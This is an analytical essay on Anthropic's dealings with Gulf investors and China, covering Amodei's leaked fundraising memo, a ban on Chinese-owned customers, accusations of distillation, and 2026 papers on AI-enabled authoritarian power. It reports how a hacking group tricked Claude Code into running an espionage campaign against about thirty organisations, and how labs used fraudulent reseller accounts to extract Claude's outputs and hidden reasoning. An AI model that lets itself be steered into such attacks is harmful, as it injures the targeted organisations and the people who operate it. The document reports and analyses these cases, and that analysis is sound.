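A similar question had come up in March 2024, when the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic to repay its customers. FTX had bought the shares for $500 million in 2021. By 2024 they made up 7.84 percent of the company and were worth about $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. Several sovereign wealth funds, which invest money on behalf of governments, were possible buyers, but Anthropic had privately ruled out Saudi Arabia. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* gave national security as the reason. Both articles repeated a CNBC report.

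Anthropic did not run the sale. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* noted that the company's founders could reject a buyer but took no part in the fundraising. According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, they did not plan to object to other sovereign funds, including Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. An Emirati investment firm then bought most of the shares, and the Dubai property group DAMAC bought a much smaller lot for $50 million. In Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*, DAMAC's chairman, Hussain Sajwani, recalls hearing of the auction at 11:30 at night, with a couple of hours left to bid.

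Anthropic gave up very little by refusing the Saudis, since the proceeds of the sale were going to FTX's customers, not to Anthropic, and other buyers were waiting. The refusal also didn't separate democracies from autocracies, since neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE is a democracy. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic wanted to raise a much larger sum from the Gulf for itself.

### What Amodei wrote to the staff

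Amodei made his case in a Slack message that WIRED obtained. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. That was almost eight times what Anthropic raised in its next funding round. He said that access to this capital would bring "a very large benefit" to a company that wanted to stay on the frontier, and that staying there without it would be "substantially harder".

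He admitted that the investments would enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

He then distinguished money from hardware. According to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025), the investments would be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage over the company. He thought the danger lay in giving authoritarian governments the supply chain of AI, meaning the chips and the data centers that house them. He had made the same argument about China since January. He also wanted to sell Claude in the region. *So Much for Ethical AI* (Tangermann) quotes him calling this a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its rules on acceptable use.

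Amodei acknowledged that the line might be hard to hold. He wrote that an investor who might put money into later rounds has "some soft power", even without any formal rights, and that this could make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future". He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums "without agreeing to some of these other things", by which he seems to have meant data centers and similar commitments.

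In a passage headed "Erosion of Standards", Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gain a lot by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". Nobody had prevented this across the industry, he wrote, and so "we're now stuck with it as an individual company". He said Anthropic was at a significant disadvantage and had to make up some of it "while remaining less objectionable".

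Finally, he warned the staff to expect a "Comms Headache" because, he wrote, the media were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". Within days, the memo's leak caused the press trouble he had predicted.

### Why Anthropic would not abstain alone

Economists call the situation Amodei described a collective-action problem. Each frontier lab can keep its distance from Gulf governments or do business with them, and Amodei's order of preference is fairly clear:

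1. Every lab keeps its distance, because something obliges them all to.
2. The other labs do business with Gulf governments, and Anthropic takes their money but builds no data centers there.
3. The other labs do business with them, and Anthropic takes nothing.

When he wrote, he thought the best outcome was already lost, and he preferred the second to the third.

The list leaves out a fourth case, in which Anthropic takes Gulf money and the others do not. If every lab would like to be the only one with Gulf backing, a promise among them to refuse it would mean little, because each would have a reason to break it. RAND's researchers found the same prisoner's dilemma in the race between countries. Amodei's remark that companies "gain a lot of advantage" from these deals suggests that he saw it this way. If he was right, only a government could have kept the labs from taking the money.

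Tangermann took him to be accusing the United States of failing to stop the race, while Kurko took him to mean that the companies lacked a united position. Tangermann's reading fits Anthropic's conduct that spring better, since the company had lobbied Washington to keep the Diffusion Rule on chip exports. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) points out that Trump rescinded the rule on the day he landed in Riyadh in May 2025, at the start of a tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Kurko notes that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang accompanied him, but no one from Anthropic did.

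The argument has a gap, because the Diffusion Rule limited where chips could go and would have left Gulf investment in American companies legal. Amodei was therefore arguing that competitors would profit from Gulf data centers and that Anthropic should make up the difference with something milder, not that Anthropic should do what a failed ban would have prohibited. This is more defensible than "everyone does it", but it depends on investment really being milder than data centers.

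### The companies Anthropic feared falling behind

The competitors mentioned in the memo are other AI companies, and the ones then making deals in the Gulf were American. OpenAI had announced a $500 billion data center project in January 2025 with backing from an Emirati state fund. None of the passages reporters quoted suggests that a Chinese lab would overtake Anthropic if Anthropic went without Qatari money.

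The danger from state rivals that Anthropic described in public only weakly supported the decision to take Gulf money, because the company's problem was with commercial competitors. If Anthropic fell behind OpenAI, another American company, the United States would still have its lead over China. Amodei's claim that democracies must lead is not a reason for Anthropic in particular to lead.

For that, Amodei needed the company's older argument that a safety-minded lab has to be at the frontier. An employee who believed this could accept the memo, but it offered little to one who had joined to keep democracies ahead of China. Amodei could have added that Gulf money invested in American labs is money Chinese labs don't get, but that argument does not appear in the quoted passages either.

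The memo is good evidence of which rivals mattered to this decision, six months after Amodei had named China as a rival. But being private does not by itself make it the truth behind Anthropic's public statements. A message about fundraising will naturally dwell on competitors, and Amodei was trying to win over employees who might object.

The memo also conflicts with Anthropic's hope of a race to the top, in which rivals would follow its example. Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024, but OpenAI still accepted Emirati backing the following January. In July 2025 Anthropic was following OpenAI in seeking Gulf money.

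### The Gulf funds that invested

Anthropic announced its first investment from a Gulf state fund about six weeks after the memo, when it listed the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) among the "significant investors" in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that the company had "previously ignored". That is fair for new investment, though an Emirati firm had owned FTX's former shares in Anthropic for more than a year.

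Next came MGX, a fund that Abu Dhabi set up to invest in AI, with Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 as founding partners. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) named MGX as one of five investors that co-led a $30 billion round, and again listed QIA as a significant investor. MGX also took part in the $65 billion round that Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May. Anthropic didn't name QIA in that announcement, but Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that QIA had taken part. According to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

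| Date | Round | Total raised from all investors | Value of the company | Gulf state funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, and QIA according to Zawya |
| November 2026 | Public offering | $81.3 billion | about $1.7 trillion | MGX |

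How much of this came from the Gulf is not public. Anthropic's announcements give only the totals, and bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) noted that QIA's stake in the first of these rounds was undisclosed. The best clue is MGX's statement to Bloomberg, which Varghese repeats, that its Anthropic shares had gained about $20 billion by the end of the first day's trading. A holding must be worth at least as much as it has gained, so MGX owned at least a little over 1 percent of Anthropic.

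We can't work out what MGX paid from the gain, because it already owned some shares before February 2026, and early shares rose far more than later ones. For example, Forbes values DAMAC's stake at $1.9 billion and traces nearly three-quarters of that to the $50 million purchase from FTX. Sajwani puts the stake at $3 billion.

In hindsight, Amodei's claim that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without Gulf money looks too strong. Between September 2025 and May 2026 Anthropic raised $108 billion, slightly more than his figure for all the capital in the Middle East. Dozens of investors contributed, most of them from outside the Gulf, and the public offering drew orders for nearly seven times the shares on sale. Anthropic could probably have stayed on the frontier without money from Qatar or Abu Dhabi, though with fewer bidders it might have had to accept worse terms. Amodei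 could not have known this in July 2025, when the company was worth far less.

MGX also backed Anthropic's competitors. It co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, and joined a $20 billion round for Musk's xAI. Abu Dhabi now owned a stake in all three American labs. Because they had all taken money from the same fund, none had gained much advantage over the others, which is roughly what happens in a collective-action problem when everyone gives in.

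### Leverage from money and from data centers

Amodei's distinction between money and data centers is sound, though limited. A government that hosts a data center controls the land, the electricity and the guards, so it could seize the chips or try to copy the models running on them. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists further dangers in an article on the loosening of chip controls for the Gulf: Chinese companies might use American chips through Gulf data centers, the UAE would gain influence over American AI policy, and the buildings would be within easy range of drones and missiles. Owning about 1 percent of a company's shares does not let an investor do any of these things, and the investor cannot take back money the company has already spent.

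The soft power that Amodei worried about comes from the prospect of more money in the next funding round. It is greatest when a company badly needs money and has few other sources. By that measure it shrank as Anthropic grew, and shrank further with the public offering, because the company can now sell shares to the public. There is no public evidence that MGX or QIA asked for a data center or any change in policy, but the terms of their investments are not public, and such influence would seldom leave a record.

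"Purely financial" also describes the contract better than it describes the investor. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security and intelligence chief, who also chairs G42. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) collects press reports and research linking him to the hacking and surveillance of Emirati dissidents. One concerns ToTok, a messaging app that The New York Times revealed in 2019 to be a secret government surveillance tool. An engineer who had worked at G42 told WIRED that AI analyzed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. Amodei wanted to keep AI away from governments that would use it this way, but MGX, chaired by the intelligence chief of such a government, now owned part of Anthropic.

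A profit on Anthropic shares can also help MGX pay for computing capacity, some of which could be in Abu Dhabi. MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding it. In France, MGX plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity with the AI lab Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance. I would not make too much of this yet, since the $20 billion gain is on paper and MGX had already raised $49 billion for its first fund.

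### How far the argument could stretch

Because "less objectionable" is a comparison, a company that uses it as a standard can lower its own standards whenever its competitors lower theirs. If OpenAI and xAI trained their largest models in the Gulf, a modest Anthropic data center in Qatar would be less objectionable than that. The reasoning about lost ground would support building the data center as well as it supported taking the money, and Amodei had already predicted that the investors might ask for one.

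He limits the argument with a separate claim that authoritarian governments must not control the supply chain, whatever other companies do. This is the only firm limit in the memo. He treats the other objections, including enriching dictators, as drawbacks to weigh against the benefits.

So far he seems to have held to it. When Anthropic announced its May 2026 round, it listed new computing capacity from Amazon, from Google and Broadcom, and from SpaceX, and did not mention the Gulf. MGX also owns shares in SpaceX, so it has a small interest in one of Anthropic's suppliers. Gulf investors did become more prominent, going from one fund on a long list to co-leading a round five months later, but their role was still limited to investing.

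The condition on selling Claude is harder to check. The Intercept examined internet address records and found that both G42 and MGX had set up their systems to give staff access to Anthropic's tools. This suggests that they use Claude but does not show what for, because drafting investment memos would leave the same traces as surveillance work. Preventing misuse depends on Anthropic's rules on acceptable use, and outsiders cannot see how the company enforces them on a customer whose chairman runs an intelligence service.

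### The charge of hypocrisy

The accusations that Amodei expected came quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* and Kurko both compared the memo with his 2024 statement that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Amodei could hold both positions consistently as long as the money bought no influence, since a fund with a small minority of the shares does not set those terms, and an autocracy that only collects a profit is not overpowering anyone.

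The Intercept made a better version of the charge in June 2026, after Anthropic had published a policy paper about the danger of authoritarian governments "like the Chinese Communist Party". The paper did not mention that another authoritarian government, the UAE's, owned part of Anthropic. The UAE outlaws political parties and a free press, and Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, gives it 18 points out of 100. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who studies AI and security, told The Intercept that the UAE, like China, was "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He concluded that Anthropic's arguments owed more to "a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy".

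Tokson agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China, so he does not object to everything the company says on the subject. But he attributes its rhetoric to a wish to avoid regulation. That explanation fits some of Anthropic's competitors better than it fits Anthropic, since Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory safety tests.

Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept, but it has a reasonable defense. The UAE is much smaller than China, buys its best chips from America and has no comparable army, so its government is less dangerous to other countries even if it treats its own people as badly. Amodei did see such states as a risk, and in January 2026 he ranked undemocratic countries with large data centers third among those that might misuse AI. He had expressed the same worry about who has the data centers in the memo.

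On this defense, though, the danger is an authoritarian government with enough chips and industry to dominate others, and very few governments besides China's fit that description. In public, Anthropic makes a broader case about democracies against authoritarian governments in general, and about the dissidents and minorities whom those governments repress with AI. That case applies to Abu Dhabi too. Amodei told his employees that the company would be enriching dictators and explained why he thought it was worth doing. The May 2026 paper states the principle without mentioning the exception for Gulf money.

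## Restrictions on Chinese-owned customers and accusations against Chinese labs

In early September 2025, within days of naming Qatar's state fund as an investor, Anthropic stopped selling Claude to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. It already refused to sell inside China, but Chinese companies had got around that by buying through subsidiaries in other countries. Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked the US government to act against China. Over the following year, it also publicly accused Chinese hackers, and then four Chinese AI developers, of misusing Claude.

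### The ownership rule

Anthropic's announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), bars companies from using its products if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from a place where Anthropic does not offer those products. The ban covers any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or through other companies, by firms headquartered in such places. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are there. The wording about control also seems to let Anthropic refuse a company with a smaller Chinese stake. China is the only restricted country the announcement names. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*, the rule took effect immediately and could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

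Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese companies are legally required to help the intelligence services, a duty Chhabra later cited to the Senate. It also had a commercial reason, which was that Chinese-owned subsidiaries might use Claude to improve their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Anthropic is one of those companies, so it openly treated protection from competitors as a benefit of the rule.

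The rule did not apply to the Gulf monarchies whose money Anthropic was seeking, because it covers only owners from places where Anthropic does not sell.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Amodei (2025) called the loss "significant short-term revenue" in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. In a February 2026 statement that NDTV quotes, he put it at "several hundred million dollars". That sounds larger than the executive's estimate, but none of these figures comes with a time period.

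The loss was small for a company growing so fast. In October 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. If the rule cost $300 million a year, that was about 4 percent of the new rate, or roughly two weeks' growth. It may have cost less, because Anthropic had complained in April that American labs could not get enough chips, and a company short of computing power can often sell to one customer what it withholds from another.

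In December Chhabra praised Anthropic before the Senate as the only frontier lab with such a rule. This also meant that no other lab had followed Anthropic's example in three months.

### A hacking campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published on 13 November, describes how a hacking group tricked Claude into attacking about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and said "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

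It gave no evidence for this in the post or in the longer report that went with it. In that report Anthropic labeled the group GTG-1002 and called it Chinese state-sponsored, without saying how confident it was. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the evidence in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not reveal everything that pointed to China.

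The overlap with known groups could be strong evidence, but outsiders cannot examine it. The office hours are weaker evidence, since an ordinary Chinese company or a criminal gang that works a regular schedule might have the same hours. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

Most experts who criticized the report doubted its claims about AI more than its claims about China. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no technical traces for defenders to look for and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited the company for coming forward but said nobody could tell which tasks AI had really sped up. Klein himself told CyberScoop that people had done the hardest part, building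 the software that directed Claude. A day after publishing the post, Anthropic corrected its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second, as the true rate was often several per second.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could have used a private model of its own with far less risk of being caught. She guessed that the hackers wanted Washington to see what they could do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected Anthropic's motives. The Stack reported that when Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain.

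None of these critics named another culprit. The hackers were probably Chinese, but the public has to take Anthropic's word for the link to the state. In the February 2026 statement that NDTV quotes, Amodei wrote of "CCP-sponsored cyberattacks", though the November report does not mention the party. This accusation had the least to do with Anthropic's business of all those it made against China, because spies do not compete with the company for customers.

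### Training on Claude's answers

The February 2026 accusations concerned competitors' use of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The developer can also have the strong model grade the weaker one's attempts or invent tasks for it to practice on. The developer sees only the strong model's answers, not its parameters, but can acquire some of the same abilities much more cheaply than by developing them alone.

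In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude through distillation on an "industrial scale". It said the three labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab wanted from Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the lab |
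|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy Chinese censors | Data attached to the requests, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers | Data attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Data attached to the requests, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

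Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the labs went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it recognized distillation by its pattern, in which hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of slightly different versions of the same request. It also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

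Anthropic gave much more detail about these accusations than about the hacking campaign. The three labs could have disputed specific claims, but none seems to have replied publicly. Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, though, and its totals depend on how well it separated the labs' requests from everyone else's.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. According to Euronext, Anthropic wrote that operators linked to Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That was far more than it had attributed to the other three labs combined. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

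### How much the copying helped

In January 2025 Amodei credited DeepSeek with impressive engineering. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and therefore did not prove that export controls had failed.

Anthropic's numbers do not support this for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, analyzed the figures and expected a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thought Anthropic had listed DeepSeek first because it was the Chinese lab Americans had heard of.

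He took the other two labs, MiniMax and Moonshot, more seriously. He estimated that together they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and that MiniMax had collected most of them. A comparable dataset for his team's Olmo 3 model had 20 billion. He thought that much data could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training.

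But distillation is harder than copying files. Lambert wrote that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a weaker model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model also has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes a lot of computing power, which Claude's output cannot replace. He called Anthropic's concern "very fair" but did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' success. He also thought restricting chip sales would do much more than trying to stop distillation, a view close to Anthropic's own.

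Lambert and Amodei disagree about how much a lab can gain from distillation. In July 2026 Amodei wrote that it could bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier but could not make them equal. Lambert thinks a student model can overtake its teacher, although he considers it unlikely. His example is Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus. He believes this was partly because Anthropic had trained Sonnet so well on Opus's outputs.

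### Where ordinary practice ends

Anthropic says in the same post that distillation is "widely used and legitimate", and that frontier labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Many developers also train on other companies' models. During Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, a lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk said that AI companies generally distill one another, and answered "Partly" when the lawyer asked whether that was a yes.

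Lambert quotes this exchange in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, his second article on the subject, and adds that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. The terms of service for Claude and ChatGPT generally forbid customers from using either product to build competing models, but he says the companies had rarely enforced that rule.

He mainly objected to the phrase "distillation attacks", which he called a "horrible term" because it made an ordinary research method sound like a crime. He preferred to say that the Chinese labs jailbroke or abused Claude, since he thought their real offense was using false identities and tricking the model into revealing reasoning that Anthropic meant to keep hidden. He feared that Congress and the White House would act against distillation in general and make it legally risky for Americans to use Chinese open-weight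 models. He expected academics and small companies to lose the most, since there was no immediate American substitute for those models, and thought the Chinese labs would probably carry on regardless.

Lambert has a stake in this because, by his own account, Ai2 trains its models partly on the outputs of closed models. But his distinction is sound, and even the White House accepts part of it. LawAI notes that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. LawAI also thinks some Chinese developers have gone well beyond ordinary practice.

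Anthropic's own restrictions also caused some of the dishonesty. An American startup can train a model on Claude's answers under its own name, and breaks only the clause about competing products. A Chinese lab cannot open an account, so it has to lie to do the same thing. That does not excuse the scale of the campaigns or the attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and the labs knew they were not allowed to use Claude.

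### Kimi K3 and Beijing's reply

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and made the model's weights available to download on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described the model as approaching American frontier performance, and Quartz (2026) noted that it cost less than its American competitors. Baptista reported that Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. American officials threatened sanctions.

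The Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded on the day Moonshot released the weights, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and were a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed out the short time between the American and Chinese releases.

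That last point has some merit. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Kimi K3 came out only five weeks later, so Moonshot could hardly have built a large model from Fable 5's answers. But it could have used them to improve a model it had nearly finished, and MiniMax had shown how quickly a lab can switch to a new Claude model.

Beijing argued both that Chinese labs had succeeded through their own research and that everybody distills, two defenses that do not fit together very well. It repeated both in September, after American intelligence agencies issued a joint warning about Chinese distillation. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes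 U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a "normal technical and commercial issue" and accused the United States of suppressing competition.

### The open letter that Anthropic did not sign

Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models", which Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as united against open models. Within days, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*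 (2026).

David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, suggested that Anthropic was using safety to shield its business from competition. Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had "never been my goal".

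He wrote that a ban would not address his concerns. His greatest fear was still an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than America's, whether or not the model was open. He thought the most dangerous model might be a secret one that its makers gave only to the Chinese army and security services. Open models might also make cyberattacks and biological attacks easier, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them after release, but he wrote that the people who would misuse them were "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

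Instead of a ban, he wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, to act against large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that openness helps safety, a question he thought tests should settle.

This is some evidence against Sacks's charge. If Anthropic mainly wanted protection from competitors, it had good reason to support a ban on Chinese models in American companies, since those companies are its customers. Amodei instead called such a ban useless for his purposes. But supporting one would also have hurt Anthropic. Almost the whole industry had just come out against restrictions, and Amodei had said in October that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, nearly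 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

The measures he did support would also help Anthropic, both in America and abroad. A ban would keep Kimi K3 out of American offices, but Moonshot could still sell its next model everywhere else. With fewer chips and less access to Claude's answers, Moonshot would have a worse model to sell in every country. Mandatory testing is different because it would apply to Anthropic's own models too.

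### Chinese models in American companies

Anthropic had a business interest in slowing the Chinese labs, and by 2026 that interest was larger than when the company introduced the ownership rule. After the accusation against Alibaba, Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, said in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that distillation could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt its future profits. He expected the doubts to matter more. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, was less worried because he thought American businesses did not yet trust Chinese models.

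Five months later, on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They found that both startups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. Anthropic had accused the Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities, including coding, which is one of the main things it sells.

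The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would leave most private companies free to use them. They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models. That would do little for Anthropic's business, since American open models could be just as cheap as Chinese ones and customers would have fewer security reasons to avoid them.

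## The 2026 papers that name the Chinese Communist Party as the main threat

Amodei wrote in July 2026 that his greatest fear was an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than America's. He had given his reasons in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about five kinds of danger from powerful AI. One is that somebody uses it to seize power, and Amodei ranks the CCP first among the groups that might try. In May Anthropic published a paper about the CCP, and in June Amodei returned to the competition between democracies and autocracies in another essay.

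### Four groups that might seize power

Amodei describes four ways to take or keep power with AI. A government could build a swarm of millions of armed drones to defeat foreign armies and follow its own citizens. It could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it. It could give people AI companions that get to know them over years and shape all their opinions. It could also use AI as a "virtual Bismarck" to plan its strategy.

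He worries most about groups that have access to the best AI, already hold a lot of political power, or have a history of repression. In order of severity, they are:

1. The CCP. China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it. The party already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs, and exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome inside China.
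2. Democracies with competitive AI. They need it to defend themselves, but AI takes so few people to operate that a government could turn it on its own citizens without needing many soldiers or officials to go along.
3. Undemocratic countries with large data centers. They do not have companies that build frontier models, but their governments could seize the data centers and run other people's models there.
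4. AI companies. Amodei finds this "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. The companies have the chips, the models and the expertise, and some could try to brainwash their millions of users. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do is illegal.

The United States would come first if the ranking considered only access to AI and political power. China ranks first because of its government's record of repression, and democracies rank lower because they have laws and customs that restrain their armies and intelligence services. The order of the first two places therefore depends on safeguards, some of which Amodei says are already eroding in some democracies.

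### Chips and North Korea

Amodei's first recommendation is not to sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centers to the CCP. He calls this "perhaps the most important single action we can take". Supporters of chip sales argue that America wins by spreading its technology around the world, which he compares to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

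Amodei's comparison of AI chips to nuclear weapons works well against the argument about market share, since a share of the market is of little use if the buyer uses the product to conquer you. It is less convincing as a description of the chips, which can run a hospital's software as easily as a surveillance system, while a nuclear weapon has only one purpose. Chips also affect the balance of power only in very large numbers, whereas a few nuclear weapons are enough to change a country's position. Amodei's comparison elsewhere of powerful AI to a country full of geniuses might be better, because it explains why the numbers matter.

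In January 2025, his case for the controls had depended on powerful AI arriving within a few years. In a footnote a year later, he wrote that he would refuse to sell China chips even if powerful AI were much further away, because China was determined to build its own chip industry whatever America sold it. In another footnote, he wrote that the controls could delay China by a few years at most, since it would eventually make its own chips. If he is right on both points, America gains little by selling the chips, but refusing to sell them only delays China, so the case for the controls still depends on when powerful AI arrives.

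### Limits on democracies

Because democracies come second on his list, Amodei also proposes limits on how they may use AI. He calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home "bright red lines". He doubts that existing American law is enough to stop mass surveillance. The government could probably record every conversation on the street without violating the Constitution. Until now it could not have made much use of the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who was loyal. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent this.

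He finds it harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons and AI systems that plan strategy, which democracies may legitimately need. He mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could direct a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight from outside the executive branch. Anthropic and the Pentagon were soon in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

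Amodei also mentions, without quite adopting it, the stronger position that autocracy may become as unworkable after powerful AI as feudalism did after the industrial revolution. Anyone who held this view would object to the CCP's rule itself, not only to its use of AI. It would then be hard to say what the party could offer in a negotiation, short of giving up power.

### The company's paper of May 2026

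Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, covered only the first of Amodei's four groups, the CCP. Anthropic said it focused on the CCP because no other regime was as able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. The paper did not discuss the danger that a democracy might use AI against its own citizens, or that an AI company might abuse its power. The intended readers may be part of the reason, since Anthropic was asking the Trump administration and Congress to act and praised both several times.

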